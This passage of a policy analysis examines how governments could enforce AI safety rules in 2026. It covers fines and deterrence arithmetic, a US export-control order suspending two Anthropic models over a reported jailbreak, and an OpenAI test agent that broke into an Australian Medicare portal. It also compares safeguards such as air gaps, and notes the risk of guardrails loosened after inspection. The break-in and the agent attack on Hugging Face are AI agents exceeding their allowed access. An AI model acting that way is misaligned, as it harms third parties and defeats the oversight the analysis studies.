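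In October, the Trump administration reversed course on its request that AI developers not share models, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said he was confident that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

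A British law requiring testing before a model's release in Britain would strengthen the institute's claim to access but would not guarantee it. A company could choose not to release its model in Britain, and the US government could forbid the company to share the model at all. The European Commission could face the same problem if a US order conflicted with one of its requests.

| | European Commission | CAISSI, United States | AI Security Institute, Britain |
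|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can demand information, fine providers and withdraw models from the EU market | None over companies | None over companies |
| Staff | More than 125 in the AI Office in 2025, with many on other tasks | No permanent head; senior staff moving to the White House | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Money | Part of the EU budget; about €9 million for outside technical help | $10 million a year allocated | Around $80 million a year |
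| Access | A right to evaluate models on the EU market | Models that developers share before release | Models that developers share, if Washington does not object |
| Technical means | Outside experts and a scientific panel | Its own tests, now unpublished | Its own tests, including simulated cyberattacks |

### The United States, China and the United Nations

No international body can inspect an AI company or punish one, and the registry proposed in the October letter would not change that.

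The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the break-in for an attack. But the channel relies on each government to report honestly, and neither may inspect the other's laboratories.

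IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification methods. Four days after the agreement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. For now, the dialogue is more likely to help with accidents than with limits on development.

The United Nations has created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which summarises evidence, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can compare their policies. The Security Council, which heard from Bengio in September, can pass resolutions that bind every member state. But the United States and China are permanent members, so either can veto a resolution that would restrict its own companies.

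LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" and focus its G20 presidency on a single set of global principles for frontier AI. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, but an agreement there could still be useful if members wrote the principles into their own laws.

### When a fine deters

As with the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty *F* that a regulator imposes with probability *p* deters a breach worth *G* to the company only if

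*p* × *F* > *G*

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover is about 11 days of revenue. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, it comes to $1.2 billion. If the company expects a 50% chance of having to pay it, the expected penalty is $600 million, so the fine deters only breaches that would bring in less than that. If skipping a safety test let the company release a model a month early and earn an extra $1 billion, it would still be $400 million better off on average after the fine.

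| Chance of the penalty | Largest gain that the EU maximum deters | Fine needed to deter a gain of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 million | 50% of turnover |
| 25% | $300 million | 20% of turnover |
| 50% | $600 million | 10% of turnover |
| 100% | $1.2 billion | 5% of turnover |

Even a 50% chance of a full fine is optimistic, because the regulator would need about an 80% chance of success at each of three steps. It has to notice the breach, prove it and impose the full amount. The Commission has never fined anyone under these rules, so companies can't estimate the chance from past cases.

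The Commission might also settle for a smaller fine, or none, to avoid a dispute over tariffs. When it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

More staff and better access would increase *p*. That could be politically easier than raising the fine, which would require EU governments and the European Parliament to change the law.

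A penalty can also grow with the size of the breach. Under US export rules, a smuggler who sells $100 million of chips can face a civil fine of $200 million. If the smuggler's profit is $30 million, a 15% chance of the full fine cancels it out. A fine based on a company's yearly turnover has the same ceiling whether the breach earns the company $50 million or $5 billion.

### Costs beyond the fine

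Being shut out of a market can cost a company more than a fine. Suppose the company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in Europe. If the Commission took its models off the European market for three months, the company would lose $2 billion in sales, well above the maximum fine. But the company knows that this would also hurt the European hospitals, banks and software firms that use its models. The threat would be more credible if these customers had alternatives, which is one reason Virkkunen wants European models.

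Reputational damage is harder to estimate. If a scandal lowers the share price of a $500 billion company by 1%, the company loses $5 billion in market value. Business customers may switch to a rival, and researchers may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. But investors may welcome a breach that puts the company ahead of its competitors. The threat of reputational damage also deters breaches only if outsiders learn about them, so it depends on incident reports and publication, much as a fine depends on detection.

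An executive who expects a large bonus for an early release may take a risk that is bad for shareholders, who would pay for any fine on the company. Prison sentences or personal fines would address this more directly than company fines, and export-control law already provides for both. Lawmakers would have to define these offences narrowly, or managers might avoid keeping records of the risks they had discussed.

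Many of the incidents of 2026 were also accidents. Nobody at Anthropic decided that its model should apply for visas, so the company did not weigh a gain from those applications against a fine. A fine can still encourage it to spend more on prevention. If an extra $20 million of monitoring would reduce the yearly chance of a $1.2 billion fine from 5% to 2%, the expected saving is $36 million, which is more than the monitoring costs.

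No legislator can make a company pay more than it owns, which limits how well penalties can deter the catastrophes that Hinton and Bengio fear. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the harm. Even if punishment were certain, its owners would have too little reason to prevent the rest.

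## Which safeguards regulators could enforce

Penalties work only if an authority learns of a breach and has power over the company responsible. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, and the company switched them off the same day. Less than a week later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server, and the government did not find out until September. These two cases are the best evidence so far of which safeguards a regulator could enforce.

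### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

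Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the order, which the government did not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The Anthropic order covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States. Read literally, it would have shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against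 a particular frontier model.

The government was worried about a reported jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other models shared it, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders could not judge who was right without seeing the evidence. If the department did use its power over weapons of mass destruction, the connection with a jailbreak for finding software flaws is far from obvious.

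Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic restored access after several weeks. Officials found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. It is unclear whether OpenAI received a formal export-control order or gave way to informal pressure. Nolan writes that the government restricted and released models in these months with few rules and little transparency.

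The order did show that a government can make a leading developer comply within a day. Violations of export law can lead to prison, and anyone abroad could have checked whether Anthropic was complying by trying to use the models. The effect on safety was smaller because the order restricted who could use the models. Anthropic's American staff could have continued to run them and train their successors. No restriction on customers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, which GPT-5.6 Sol took part in during one of OpenAI's own tests.

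### The Medicare breach

Six days after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it tried a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

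Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email |
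| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

No Australian law required OpenAI to report any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report either, because nobody died or was injured.

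OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the month between discovering the breach and notifying those affected "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). A 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's RAISE Act would have removed most of that month. But nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and only an earlier search of its records could have shortened that period.

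Such searches are expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 million gigabytes of records, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Congress allocated $10 million to the American testing centre for a year, which would pay for less than three weeks of this review. A regulator would therefore have to make companies search their own records and then check samples of the results itself.

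The victim's own monitoring did not catch the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years. OpenAI's email about the flaw went unread for almost 36 hours, so a duty to report would also require someone on call to read the reports.

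OpenAI apologised, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties and to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review asks the government to consider requiring incident reports within a set time and protecting developers who disclose incidents and near-misses.

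OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australian law forbids breaking into computers, but these offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in.

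To close this gap, the review suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be liable if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm, but they would have to show what a careful developer would have done. Technical safeguards could set that standard. If most developers isolated their untested agents, a company that gave an untested agent internet access without the usual safeguards would have a weak defence. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

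### Eight safeguards compared

The table assumes that the law requires each safeguard in the country where the developer works. The last column gives a judgement of whether an authority could enforce that requirement now, by about the end of 2028, or only with unproven technology.

| Safeguard | Who detects a breach | Who decides to act | What is stopped | What happens on refusal | Capacity to enforce it |
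|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Inspectors at known data centres; employees | Government | Large training runs | Court order; prosecution of managers | Now, within one country |
| Speed limit | Evaluators who test internal models | Regulator | Training that would exceed the limit | Fine; order to stop | Unproven technology |
| Threshold | Evaluators who test for a named capability | Regulator, by a rule set beforehand | Training or release until the developer adds protections | Fine; sales ban | Two years for cyberattacks; unproven for deception |
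| Licence | Regulator, from its own register | Regulator | Unlicensed training or release | Prosecution; sales ban | Two years for basic conditions; unproven for proof of safety |
| Air gap | Inspectors who examine the connections | Regulator | Outside connections of untested models | Order to close the test site | Now |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator | Agency that receives the reports | Nothing directly | Fine; loss of permission to train | Two years |
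| Compute cap | Inspectors; chip and power records | Regulator | Training runs above the cap | Seizure of chips | Two years for declared sites; unproven for hidden ones |
| Safe design | Inspectors who examine the training | Regulator | Release of other kinds of system | Sales ban | Unproven technology |

A pause is among the easiest safeguards to enforce. The Institute for Progress argues that a government may already be able to enforce limits on domestic AI development without new technology, because the threat of legal action could be enough. There are only a few frontier developers, their largest sites are known, and hundreds of employees would notice a forbidden training run. Anthropic's immediate compliance in June partly supports this argument, but foreign customers could see that Fable 5 was unavailable, whereas a company could continue training without any customer noticing. A national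 pause would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and whistleblowers. It would also miss small experiments, and an international pause would need far more inspection.

Regulators could enforce an air gap without new science, because a network engineer can check whether a machine has an outside connection. They would have to hire or contract such engineers, but would not need many for a handful of developers. Deciding which tests to exempt is harder. OpenAI had told the agent in the Medicare case to find information online, so an offline version of that test would have needed saved copies of the websites.

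A threshold is easier to enforce than a speed limit because an evaluator only has to measure one ability. US officials have already compared GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's restricted models this way, and Britain's AI Security Institute runs simulated cyberattacks. A speed limit needs a reliable scale for general progress. Nobody yet has such a scale for the most capable models, or a dependable test for deception.

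Whether regulators could enforce licensing depends on what a developer has to prove. Within two years, a regulator could probably deny licences to companies that leave model weights unsecured or keep evaluators out. Russell and Bengio also want developers to prove that the system itself is safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the most capable models.

To embed evaluators at AI developers, regulators would mainly need to recruit them and have a legal right of entry. METR has six people at Anthropic. Teams of that size at ten developers would need 60 people, about a third of the staff that IFP wants for the American testing centre. The centre would have to compete for these people with companies that pay much more.

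Two years may also be too long. IFP cites estimates by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. METR's simple forecast, in which AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032, would leave regulators more time. Since nobody knows which forecast is more accurate, it makes sense to start with the air gap, which regulators could enforce now, and recruit evaluators in the meantime.

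### Do technical safeguards reduce the regulator's work?

One argument for technical safeguards is that they work even when nobody is watching. An agent without a network connection could not have entered the Medicare portal, no matter how long OpenAI took to search its records or Services Australia took to read its email. Checking a test machine's connections might take an afternoon, whereas the breach led to a review involving six government bodies. A regulator that relies on such safeguards would have fewer incidents to investigate.

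The opposing argument is that each device gives the regulator something else to inspect. Somebody must check that the developer installed it, that it works, and that nobody switched it off after the last inspection. Anthropic and its testing partner believed their test environment was offline when it was actually connected to the internet. A false sense of security can be worse than an obvious risk, because people give a model more freedom when they think it cannot escape.

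An AI developer could run a strict guardrail during inspections and loosen it afterwards, so a regulator would need evidence from normal operation. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution for its duration. Regulators approved the cars for years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road and found that the cars polluted more than in the tests.

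The work of enforcing a safeguard depends on how many places the regulator has to check, so good design can save more work than extra inspectors. Suppose a developer has 200 separate test environments, and an inspector examines 60 at random. If ten of the 200 have an internet connection by mistake, the inspector has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 30%, and one may be enough for agents to escape. But if all 200 are in a building with a single outside line, the inspector can check that line and look for wireless equipment.

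By this standard, physically isolating AI systems and recording chips at the few factories that make them would both reduce the regulator's work. Guardrail models would probably increase it, because inspectors would have to examine the guardrail's training, its risk limit and every new version, and confirm that the agents run behind it. Embedded evaluators would do much of the checking but would not make it unnecessary. If a developer refuses to install any safeguard, the regulator still has all its original work to do.

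### The Institute for Progress's proposals

IFP published 23 recommendations in August 2026 to prepare the United States for automated AI research. It does not think such research currently justifies a slowdown, and wants the government to improve its information and options first.

To make their AI development more visible, companies would publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, how often people review AI's work, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. IFP would leave these disclosures voluntary, but it would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose information on risk management and incidents and publish the documents that set out how they want their models to behave.

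The Medicare case supports compulsory incident reports. Figures on research that companies publish voluntarily are a weaker basis for enforcement, since a company could stop publishing them just as its progress became alarming. The compulsory, confidential reports that GovAI proposes would suit a regulator better.

IFP also wants a clearer division of work within the government. The testing centre would be the main source of technical expertise, while other agencies would handle risks in their own fields, such as the Treasury in finance and the National Security Agency in cybersecurity. The centre would also organise outside evaluators and help companies pay for safety work. Intelligence agencies would follow Chinese AI development more closely and find ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation. Without such monitoring, an agreement with China would be risky because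 American inspectors could see only the sites that Beijing declared.

The centre would also write guidelines for a sudden acceleration, covering risk thresholds and the human oversight that automated research needs. Companies would not have to follow them exactly. The guidelines would be useful mainly because officials and companies would have worked out a response beforehand, which neither seems to have done before the June order.

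To develop verification technology, IFP proposes a consortium led jointly by the centre and industry, with separate research programmes at two federal funding agencies.

However, better monitoring does not always make a slowdown easier. In *Import AI 468*, Clark summarises a mathematical model from *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia University. In the model, two companies compete, and the risk of a disaster that destroys the value of both grows as they advance their technology. Each would like to stop, but would prefer the other to stop first.

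A moderate improvement in monitoring can make coordination harder before further improvement makes it easier. If a company needs a year to find out whether its rival has stopped, waiting for confirmation means another year of dangerous development, so it may be willing to stop first if it trusts its rival enough. If it can find out in a month, waiting is less dangerous, and each company may wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, a company that keeps racing gains little before its rival notices and responds, so both can stop together. With very little trust, the companies in the model always race until the disaster happens.

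The model leaves out governments, which could remove the problem by requiring both companies to stop on the same date. The model is more relevant to agreements between the United States and China, because no higher authority could impose a date on both countries.

### Abuse of power and advantages for large companies

A government that can stop an AI model can use this power against a company it dislikes. Just Security reports speculation that the government used the June order to single out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. OpenAI's later difficulties with GPT-5.6 make this explanation less likely, because they suggest that officials applied a similar standard to a rival. But the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't rule it out.

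The Commerce Department acted in this case without a new law, though opponents of regulation could cite the case as a reason not to give the government new powers. Just Security expects that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except more private orders of this kind. Refusing to pass a law would therefore leave officials with a power they can use without publishing their reasons.

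Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law creating that process could require the same tests for all models of similar capability, let companies appeal to a court, and make an emergency order expire after 30 days unless the agency showed its evidence to a judge. Under the 30-day limit, officials would have had to justify the June order by 12 July. A law might make such orders more common, but companies would know how to challenge them.

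New rules could also favour large companies. IFP wants to avoid policies that put cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies, but some of its own proposals carry this risk. The centre would pay for safety work at the companies it evaluates, which could make it reluctant to criticise them, and its guidelines would include plans to preserve AI companies' commercial viability. Newcomers might get much less help. Congress could reduce the risk by opening the funding to smaller developers and assigning the evaluations to staff who don't award it.

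The cost to newcomers also depends on the safeguard. Hinton models licensing on drug approval, and few newcomers could afford a licence that cost as much as that. Keeping a test machine offline costs very little, however, and a company with 20 employees can do it as easily as OpenAI.
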